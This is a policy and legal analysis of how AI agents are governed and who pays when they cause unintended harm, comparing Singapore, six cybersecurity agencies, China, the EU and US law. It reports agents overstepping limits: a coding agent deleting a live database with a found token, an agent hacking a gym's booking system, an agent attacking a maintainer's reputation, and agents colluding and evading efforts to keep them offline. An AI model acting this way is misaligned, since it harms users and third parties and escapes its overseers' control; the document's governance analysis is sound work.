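The Code's transparency chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, partly fixes this. Developers must give documentation to firms that build on their models. They must also answer, normally within 14 days, requests for further information that those firms need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. This right is useful, but a firm has to know what to ask, and the developer can withhold trade secrets. Developers send the full safety report to the AI Office, not to the firm, and publish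 a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A small firm might therefore never learn that a model took severely harmful actions in most runs of a simulated exercise, unless the developer chose to publish the result, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. Requiring developers to pass on test results about unauthorised actions would be a small burden, since they already have to produce much of this evidence for the regulator.

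### The case for flexible duties

The Code's lack of detail has a good defence. Samwald and colleagues state that because AI is changing so quickly, developers should interpret the Code by its purpose to keep it relevant. They treat the best methods for making models safe as an open problem, and allow a developer to use a different method if the developer can show that it works at least as well.

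The message board on which OpenAI's agents shared their exploits supports this view. A drafter in 2025 would probably not have written a rule against agents leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages, but a general duty to consider collusion between models covers that behaviour. A detailed list of safeguards might also have encouraged developers to do only what was on it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer makes most of the judgments. It sets its own risk limits, decides what is "appropriate" and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under California's approach, a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

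A law can combine flexible aims with a few fixed duties. A deadline for reporting any escape from a test environment and a duty to keep transcripts would not depend on which safety techniques are current. Lawmakers can also plan for revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

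### Smaller models, smaller harms and assembled agents

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do and a worse guide to the damage an agent could cause. Deleting PocketOS's live database took one access token with broad permissions and one command, and a much smaller model could have sent that command. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold but outside both state laws. California's legislature acknowledged this limitation, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

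A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, has to report a critical safety incident in either state, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

The harm thresholds leave out nearly everything that has happened in ordinary use. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer's reputation comes close to a catastrophe. The Code's category of serious harm to property probably doesn't cover a database that the host recovered. Harm spread across many victims may not count either. If a coding agent made the same mistake at 10,000 small firms and each lost $150,000, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was the "single incident" that both state laws require.

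Rules on model developers are weakest when someone else builds the agent. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, though developers should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Anthropic could foresee that people would use Claude to write code, but hardly that a car-rental software company would have a token for its whole hosting account within the agent's reach. Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties for that change, but connecting a model to email and a web browser does not obviously count as modifying it.

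The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer, ran it on several companies' models. Each developer could have met all its duties without learning that the agent existed.

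## Which governance frameworks were written for AI agents, and what do they require?

MJ Rathbun's operator and PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its live database, decided what their agents could access and how closely to watch them. Since January 2026, several governments have published guidance on such decisions. Singapore's is the most detailed, the most cautious comes from six cybersecurity agencies, and China has the most ambitious plans. The EU has mostly applied its existing rules to agents, and the US has begun work on technical standards. Very little of this is binding, and most of it concerns the organisation that deploys the agent.

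### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. According to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

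IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) first asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deploying an agent. It distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). An assistant that can only read job applications and follows a fixed procedure has a small action-space and little autonomy. Risk also depends on whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can reach outside systems, and whether its actions are reversible.

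Dayos, a company that automates office software, applied this thinking to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Because Dayos sorts actions by their consequences, rather than sorting systems by their purpose as the AI Act does, its limits can still apply when an agent strays from its purpose.

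IMDA also lists "unauthorised actions", meaning actions outside an agent's permitted scope or authority, as a separate type of risk. Under Singapore's framework, lawyers only need to ask what the agent had permission to do, whereas the AI Act makes them ask whether the agent's choice was a use that the provider intended or could foresee. IMDA prefers to enforce permissions outside the model, by withholding a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

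The second part of the framework concerns human accountability. People should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of character for the agent, and the organisation should monitor how they review them. Very quick answers may mean that reviewers are tired or trust the agent too much. A low rate of refusals may mean that they are rubber-stamping, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users would be worth investigating. If an agent needs approval and no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

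The technical part covers testing, gradual release and monitoring. IMDA recommends testing the whole sequence of an agent's actions repeatedly, because the same input can produce different behaviour. In one trial by Google and Singaporean government bodies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. After release, organisations should keep logs that nobody can delete, and should halt an agent and call a supervisor if it attempts unauthorised access.

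Finally, organisations should tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and should train staff so they can still do the work without it. This advice does little for outsiders such as Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked. He was not a user of the agent, so an operator who followed the advice might still not have told him whom to contact.

### Low-risk tasks only

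*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider simpler options, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released this joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

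The cybersecurity agencies' position is much stricter than Singapore's. IMDA's case studies include agents that shortlist job candidates, run a payroll and analyse the wealth of private-banking customers, all with human checks or technical limits. The agencies would presumably rule out all three for now, since each involves sensitive data.

The agencies discuss attackers in most detail, but they also expect agents to misbehave even when no one attacks them. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. The agencies recommend that organisations give agents short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, forbid agents to change their own privileges, and keep logs where agents cannot alter them. They also say that the organisation, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval, and that in uncertain situations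 the agent should stop and escalate to a person.

PocketOS could have avoided the deletion by following almost any of this advice. Choosing low-risk tasks would have helped least, because the job looked routine until the agent found a powerful token. The agencies also recommend controls that stop an agent from moving from approved tasks to riskier ones, and these matter more than the initial choice of task.

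### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the guidelines, officially called the Implementation Opinions. The guidelines promote agents in industry and government as much as they restrain them.

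Clause 6 divides decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed what the user has authorised. That prohibition is the most direct statement in any of these documents about an agent exceeding its authority. The clause does not specify which decisions belong in each category, and it leaves later rules and standards to settle whether an agent may delete files or make a payment without asking.

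Under the Opinions, regulators decide which uses of agents to permit in sensitive sectors and can require companies to file details with the authorities, submit to testing and recall products. For lower-risk settings such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A coding agent in an ordinary office might therefore face light controls despite its reach, much as it does under the AI Act.

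Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the document as "high-level opinions". Most clauses list things for officials to research, develop or improve, so the document will affect companies mainly through the rules and standards that follow.

### The EU and the US

The European Commission holds that the AI Act already covers agents. It highlights the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents. The Commission says it will consider a strategy for agents if one is needed.

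Later guidance has added details without creating a separate regime. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* reports that the Commission published its final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are non-binding, although the duties are law. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that some wording is directed specifically at agents. AAIF, an industry body, explains that providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Data protection authorities have begun to comment too, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports a note by the French authority and commentary by its British and Spanish counterparts.

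The Commission is confident in its existing rules, which are now being tested in practice. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the requests concern the summer's break-ins and came after the AI Office found voluntary disclosures insufficient. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) had already reported in September that legal experts dispute how far the Act covers such incidents. The requests show that regulators can at least ask questions while that dispute continues.

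In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its first two documents, a request for information about agent security and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. Both sought comments and set no requirements. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies could apply existing access standards to agents. It adds that NIST's nonbinding frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing standards.

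### Identity and registration

Nearly all these efforts include a way to identify each agent and trace it to someone responsible. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is weak unless the supervising agent is linked to a person. A central catalogue should record every agent and its permissions, so that the organisation can find and remove those it no longer needs.

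An agent's permissions should also be temporary, non-transferable and no wider than those of the person who granted them. This is difficult because current access systems are generally built for a single user with fixed permissions. If a purchasing agent works for both a junior buyer with a €5,000 limit and a director with a €500,000 limit, the system must identify which of them the agent is acting for each time it spends money. This becomes harder if the agent passes tasks to helper agents it creates.

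The cybersecurity agencies go further by recommending that organisations deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. This works even if an agent has no operator, because the system it tries to enter blocks it. However, an attacker can misuse a trusted agent's identity. In the agencies' example, an attacker gains control of a procurement agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record these actions under the trusted agent's identity.

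China is considering registration on a much larger scale. The Opinions propose exploring platforms that would issue digital identities to agents, let them find one another, and hold information about their developers, capabilities and compliance certificates. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported the first national standard for connecting agents in June.

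A company's own catalogue helps it keep track of its agents. A shared registry could also help outsiders, such as a supplier who wants to find out who is responsible for a purchasing agent. The registry would need to list what each agent is authorized to do as well as what it can do, since an agent able to sign a contract may not have permission to. Registration would have done little about MJ Rathbun, whose operator wanted to remain anonymous, unless code-hosting sites had blocked unregistered agents, which would also have shut out harmless hobby projects.

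### The frameworks compared

| | Singapore | Six cybersecurity agencies | China's Opinions | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Policy document; later rules can bind | Binding; guidance on it is not |
| Who has the duties | Mainly the deploying organisation | Developers, vendors and operators | Depends on the sector and later rules | Model developer, provider and deployer |
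| Limits on permissions | Minimum access, enforced outside the model where possible | Minimum access, low-risk tasks only | Agents must stay within the user's authorisation | No specific limits; high-risk systems need risk controls |
| Identity and logging | Unique identity, central catalogue, permanent logs | Cryptographic identity, trusted registry, protected logs | Registration platforms under study; traceability in key uses | Logs for high-risk systems; no agent identity |
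| If an agent exceeds its task | Halt it and call a supervisor | Stop, escalate and cut permissions | Tools to detect, block and recover | No general rule; deployers suspend high-risk systems that pose a risk |
| Agent without an operator | Not covered | Not covered, but registries can keep it out | Not addressed directly | Provider's duties may remain; nobody has the deployer's |

The last row shows the largest gap, because a framework that holds the deploying organisation accountable applies to nobody once that organisation has disappeared. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of uncontrollable agents overstated, because people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and shutdowns. Those limits are useful, but somebody has to set them and be able to enforce them.

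### A contract nobody authorised

Suppose a food manufacturer tells its AI purchasing agent to collect three quotes for packaging. One supplier offers 12% off to anyone who signs that day. Although nobody has given the agent permission to sign anything, it accepts a two-year contract worth €180,000 on the supplier's website.

The cybersecurity agencies' guidance is the strictest for this case. A manufacturer that followed it might use an agent to collect quotes, but would not let the agent commit the company to large purchases. The agent would have no standing access to payment or signing systems, and a person would approve any high-impact action in advance. If the agent signed anyway, monitoring should flag the difference between its task and its behaviour and automatically restrict its permissions. A named person would be responsible for dealing with the error.

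Even so, the agent might still accept a contract, because it needs a web browser to collect quotes and can click an "accept" button in the same browser. It could also accept by sending an email that reads "we agree to your terms." The agencies suggest human approval for some traffic leaving the network, which would catch both, but the manufacturer would then have to review routine requests for quotes too. One of IMDA's case studies describes a narrower solution. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, gives its payroll agent a digital credential that states a maximum payment for each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. This would work for purchases on other companies' websites only if suppliers checked the buyer's credential before accepting an order.

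The AI Act is the only binding instrument in the table, but it requires the least in this case. Buying packaging is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the Act's duties on oversight, logs and suspension don't apply. The provider must design the agent so that a human salesperson would know they were dealing with AI, but an agent buying through a website may never deal with one. If the agent manipulated nobody, its provider and the manufacturer may not have broken any rule in the Act.

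Singapore's framework is closer to the cybersecurity agencies' guidance. IMDA specifically says a person should approve contracts, which are hard to reverse because they create further obligations. China's Opinions most directly condemn exceeding authority, but they would probably treat the agent as office software and leave the details to self-assessment. Contract law, not any of these documents, determines whether the manufacturer has to pay for the packaging.

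### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Voluntary guidance can be updated quickly, which is a clear advantage in a field that changes this fast. Singapore revised its framework within four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies, and added advice on risks from interacting agents and on measuring whether human reviewers are paying attention. By contrast, the EU agreed its main duties on high-risk systems before agents were common, and those duties still do not apply. Guidance can also include details that would soon be outdated in a statute, such as which connections a coding agent should have in its first months.

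Voluntary guidance works only if people are willing to follow it. IMDA advises people who run OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, not to leave it unsupervised for extended periods. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent unsupervised for long stretches, and no voluntary framework would have given Shambaugh a remedy.

Guidance for deployers also assigns responsibility to organisations that control only part of the risk. IMDA recommends that deployers demand transparency and security features from vendors, and limit what they use agents for if vendors refuse. Neither a large bank nor a firm with one recruiter can retrain the model, but the bank can negotiate for these features, while the smaller firm will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

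There is limited evidence of uptake. IMDA's case studies come from the organisations themselves, several of which sell agents or agent controls. The studies describe the controls, and sometimes the hours or money saved, but don't compare how often agents exceeded their authority before and after the controls were introduced. Some of the practices also predate the framework, so it may be documenting what careful organisations already did more than changing what others do. For example, GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, began its cautious release of coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework's launch.

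One case study is hard to reconcile with the framework's central advice to give each agent the minimum access it needs. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock and gives its internal system access to as much information as possible. IMDA includes the case because the company placed stricter controls on an agent that talks to outsiders. The framework is voluntary, so the company does not have to change how much access its internal system has.

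Chinese companies have signed public commitments on AI agents. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported an agreement on personal information in July. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reported that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader convention in November. Its eight measures include trust systems and security defences, but also faster deployment of agents across industry. Signing such a document is weak evidence that the signatories have limited their agents' permissions.

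Companies responded much more visibly to a binding Chinese rule on a different subject. Chen reports in *Are we human?* (2026) that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised agents in their chatbots before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. Those rules cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exclude workplace assistants, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The episode supports the case for binding rules, since the companies acted before the deadline. The drawback is that they removed the features altogether, and users lost access to their old conversations.

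Governments could get some of the same effect without a new statute by requiring the agents they buy to follow the guidance. A public body could refuse to buy an agent that lacks its own identity, permanent logs or a way to block unapproved contracts. Vendors would have a reason to build those features for all their customers, including small firms with no bargaining power. Purchasing rules would not affect people who assemble an agent from free software and run it anonymously.

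## Who pays under existing law when no one intended the harm?

When an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended, the business running it is usually the easiest party to sue, and the developer of the underlying model is usually the hardest. Courts regularly make people pay for accidents, so the lack of intent doesn't by itself defeat a claim. But a victim has to bring one of a few established kinds of legal claim, and an agent's unforeseen behaviour can defeat each at a different point.

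A small case from Australia is useful for comparing the routes. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man wanted a place in a fully booked fitness class and left the job to his AI agent, which allegedly broke into the gym's reservation software and took away another customer's place. Suppose the gym spends $5,000 repairing its system and wants the money back. (Prosecuting anyone would be harder, because hacking offences usually require proof of intent.)

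### Negligence

The gym could sue the user for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. It would have to prove that he owed it a duty of care, that he fell short of it, and that his carelessness caused its loss. People only have to guard against harm they could reasonably foresee, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with suing people who use agents. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and its user can't foresee all of them.

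The user might argue that he expected the agent to wait for a cancellation. The gym could reply that there are few honest ways to get into a full class. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* acknowledges that a person who sets a task can sometimes foresee the steps needed to complete it. The gym would usually have to show only that he could foresee the general kind of harm, not the agent's exact method.

The gym could sue the model's developer too. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, relies on the user's control over an AI system and on the developer's ability to foresee its uses and harms. Agents weaken both. The user did not choose the method and the developer had never heard of the gym, so each can reasonably argue that the other should pay.

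Those arguments get weaker as agents' failures become better known. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, Anna Collard expects that calling a failure a "misconfiguration" could also become evidence of carelessness, because investigators will ask why an agent had access it did not need. Meta and Anthropic both attributed their models' break-ins to faulty set-ups, an explanation that may reassure people about the models but comes close to admitting that somebody was careless.

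A careless defendant may owe nothing if the loss is purely financial, because courts in many countries restrict negligence claims when the defendant has injured nobody and damaged no property. This is a serious obstacle to claims over AI agents, because agents mostly damage data and accounts, and it is often unclear whether data counts as property.

### Product liability

The gym could try a product liability claim against the company that made the agent. Such a claim depends more on the condition of the product than on the maker's conduct. The gym would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

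In the United States, the claim might fail before the gym could prove either. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that American courts often decline to treat software as a product, because they see it as providing only information and recommendations, and steer plaintiffs towards negligence claims instead. In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, the court separated the chatbot's design from the content of its messages and refused to dismiss the product claim. The ruling only let the case continue, but the distinction fits agents well, because an agent that breaks into a booking system has done much more than provide information, and its maker chose to let it run commands without asking.

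Foreseeability also matters when the gym tries to prove a defect, because under US law a design is often defective only if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative. There is also no accepted failure rate for judging the agent. If it breaks into a system once in 20,000 bookings, a court has to decide without that benchmark whether it is defective or merely imperfect.

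### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, the gym would only have to show that the agent was carrying out the user's task when it broke in, not that the user was careless or could have foreseen the hacking.

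An employee who breaks a rule can still be acting within the scope of the job. If a delivery driver speeds to finish a round and hits a cyclist, the employer normally pays, but probably not if the driver has taken the van on holiday. By that standard, most of the agents in the 2026 incidents stayed within scope, because they were trying to finish their tasks.

*Operational Agency* argues that the analogy fails, partly because agency requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons, and partly because the user has too little control over the software. The point about control is not very convincing, because employers often can't control how skilled staff work either. A bigger obstacle is that vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, and software can't commit a wrong because it has no legal duties to breach. A court could instead ask whether a human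 assistant who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, but it would be making new law.

### Contracts and apparent authority

Agency law mainly determines when one person's acts bind another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a principal is responsible for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal has allowed, and apparent authority from what the principal has led outsiders to believe.

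The food manufacturer's purchasing agent had permission to collect quotes but accepted a €180,000 packaging contract, so it acted without actual authority. The supplier would need to show apparent authority, for example by showing that the manufacturer had given the agent an account with ordering rights or had paid for its earlier orders. The manufacturer has a better defence if the agent only clicked a button on a public website. But US electronic-transactions law already recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expects courts to treat an AI agent as its deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to the deal. The manufacturer should therefore expect to pay unless the supplier had reason to know that the agent was exceeding its authority.

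A pending US Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on online platforms. The bill would bar those agents from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, according to a draft summary from Senator Warner's office (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

The best-known decision in this area is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, recounted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the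 airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

The tribunal decided the case as one of careless misinformation, so the decision is weak authority on agency law, and it does not bind other courts. It is also an easier case than most involving agents, because the chatbot was answering a customer's question, which is what Air Canada had put it on its website to do.

PYMNTS reported in March 2026 that US judges were applying a federal hacking statute and a California privacy statute to disputes over AI agents. Their rulings can determine which systems an agent may enter, but they don't settle who pays when an agent does something its user never wanted.

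### The EU's new product rules

The EU will soon make one of these routes much easier, but only for some victims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The maker is strictly liable, so the victim doesn't have to prove fault.

Suppose that in January 2027 a student buys a new AI assistant that deletes ten years of family photos while tidying a hard drive. The student must show that the assistant lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. The court must consider how the assistant's ability to keep learning, and other products likely to be connected to it, affect its safety. If the deletion was an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, the court presumes a defect unless the maker proves otherwise. It can also presume in the student's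 favour when a defect is likely but the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the student can claim the full amount from either company. Neither can use its terms of service to avoid paying. The maker also can't avoid liability by arguing that the fault appeared after the sale, if the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. That rule should cover many agents whose behaviour changes over time.

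A maker can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems well suited to unforeseen behaviour, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the maker knew. After the incidents of 2026, a maker would struggle to prove that an agent's tendency to exceed its task was undiscoverable. The model developer has another defence if the defect came from the design of the assistant built on its model.

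If a freelance photographer lost a client's wedding pictures in the same way, the directive would offer nothing, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, so it also offers nothing to a company such as PocketOS or Hugging Face. Nor does it cover money lost on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. (The student may not receive much either, since compensation for sentimental value depends on national law.)

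The directive also needs national legislation, and some countries are late. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in June that many member states were making little progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that with five days left before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament. EU law generally doesn't let one private party enforce a directive directly against another, so an Austrian victim may have to rely on the old rules until parliament passes a law.

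The EU had planned a second law for the claims that product liability leaves out. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants in negligence-type cases by making it easier to obtain evidence and, in some circumstances, presuming that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Both the photographer and a company could have used it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

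Some lawmakers want to revive the withdrawn liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the political groups supporting the Commission's president disagree about reviving the rules.

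### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred defendants from using Air Canada's argument since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy is narrow because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and it knew of no defendant who had won with the banned argument. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, and may use much of the same evidence to do so.

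AB 316 also does not specify how courts should divide responsibility when several companies' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan (2026) suggests a few rules legislators could choose from. One rule would presume that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise.

### The FTC and Congress

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Austin on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

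That description fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because the agents got around OpenAI's attempts to keep them offline. Ferguson's conclusion could still be right, since a company can be responsible for a tool that does not follow instructions. But he has taken a fairly narrow view of a technology provider's responsibility. In his 2024 dissent from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, he argued that a provider is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law. His remarks in Austin are not law, and private parties can't sue under the FTC Act.

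The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Current law often doesn't make creators liable, and several members of Congress want to change that.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls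 out AI liability proposal*. A third proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems, which would settle whether software is a product. Private parties could sue under it, according to a summary published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to cover new situations, but he also asked for new legislation. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested a right to sue over agents' cyberattacks, and strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to them. These proposals would help Hugging Face more than PocketOS, whose agent used a valid token to delete a database and injured nobody.

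### Who would pay for the PocketOS deletion?

PocketOS temporarily lost its live database when a coding agent found a powerful access token and used it to delete the database. Suppose PocketOS and some of the car-rental firms that use its software sue in California. The possible defendants are PocketOS itself, the coding-tool company Cursor, the model developer Anthropic and the cloud host Railway.

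| Defendant | Negligence | Product liability | Employer-style liability | Agency law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Plausible; the token was within the agent's reach | Weak; the rental firms mainly lost money | The best fit, if courts extend the rule to software | Links PocketOS to the deletion command |
| Cursor | Plausible; nobody had to confirm the deletion | Possible design defect, but the loss was financial | Weak; Cursor did not set the task | Weak; the agent was not acting for Cursor |
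| Anthropic | Difficult; other companies' choices came in between | Possible defective component, but the loss was financial | Weak; Anthropic did not set the task | Weak; the agent was not acting for Anthropic |
| Railway | Plausible; programs had no time to undo a deletion | Weak; hosting is mostly a service | None; the agent was not working for Railway | Gives Railway a defence |

The rental firms would probably start with PocketOS, because they have contracts with it and may not need any of the four routes. If they sue in negligence, they can argue that a careful company would not keep such a token where an agent could find it. PocketOS could answer that it had given the agent explicit safety rules, which Brinsa confirms, and that Railway had not made clear how much access the token gave. But under a standard of ordinary care, written rules are a weak substitute for removing the token.

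PocketOS could in turn blame Railway, which let people undo deletions made on its website for 48 hours but didn't do the same for deletions made by programs. Railway changed this after the incident, but American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness. The website's 48-hour delay is better evidence, because it shows that Railway already had an easy precaution and had applied it only to people. Railway would argue in its defence that it received a valid command with its customer's token. This argument resembles apparent authority, although leaving a token in a file is not quite the same as telling Railway that the agent could use it.

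The case against Cursor depends largely on its settings. PocketOS has a good argument that the design was careless if the tool deleted the volume without asking by default, but a much weaker one if PocketOS had turned confirmations off. Software contracts also commonly limit what a customer can recover, which could protect Cursor and Railway even if both were at fault.

Anthropic is the most likely to escape liability. PocketOS would have to show that Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of action in April 2026 and could reasonably have trained Claude to avoid it, and the evidence for both is in Anthropic's records. An early version of the same model had broken into other companies' systems that January, but Anthropic had not yet discovered this when the PocketOS agent deleted the database. Even if PocketOS obtained those records, Anthropic could point out that it had not stored the token,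 designed the coding tool or set Railway's deletion rules.

A finding of even slight fault could still be expensive for Anthropic. Suppose a rental firm proves a loss of $20,000, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to PocketOS, 30% to Railway, 15% to Cursor and 5% to Anthropic (the percentages are invented). California generally lets the firm collect its whole economic loss from any of them, so Anthropic might have to pay $20,000 and then recover $19,000 from the others. A plaintiff would therefore want to include the richest company in the suit. If PocketOS sued over its own loss of $100,000, its half of the fault would reduce the claim to $50,000.

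In practice, PocketOS would probably bear much of its own loss and pay some of its customers' losses. Lawyers might advise against suing, since Railway recovered the data and most of the remaining harm was 30 hours of disruption.

### Is there a gap?

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed an agent's instructions, gave it authority and controlled the evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that negligence and product liability already offer the basic tools for dealing with harm from AI products, with makers liable for defects and users for careless use.

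The PocketOS case supports Rossini on developers. Ordinary law would hold someone liable, but probably the small company that left the token where the agent could find it. Anthropic, which trained the model, would probably pay nothing. The case also shows that "whoever granted the authority" can be hard to identify. PocketOS kept the token, Railway set its permissions, and nobody gave it to the agent for that job.

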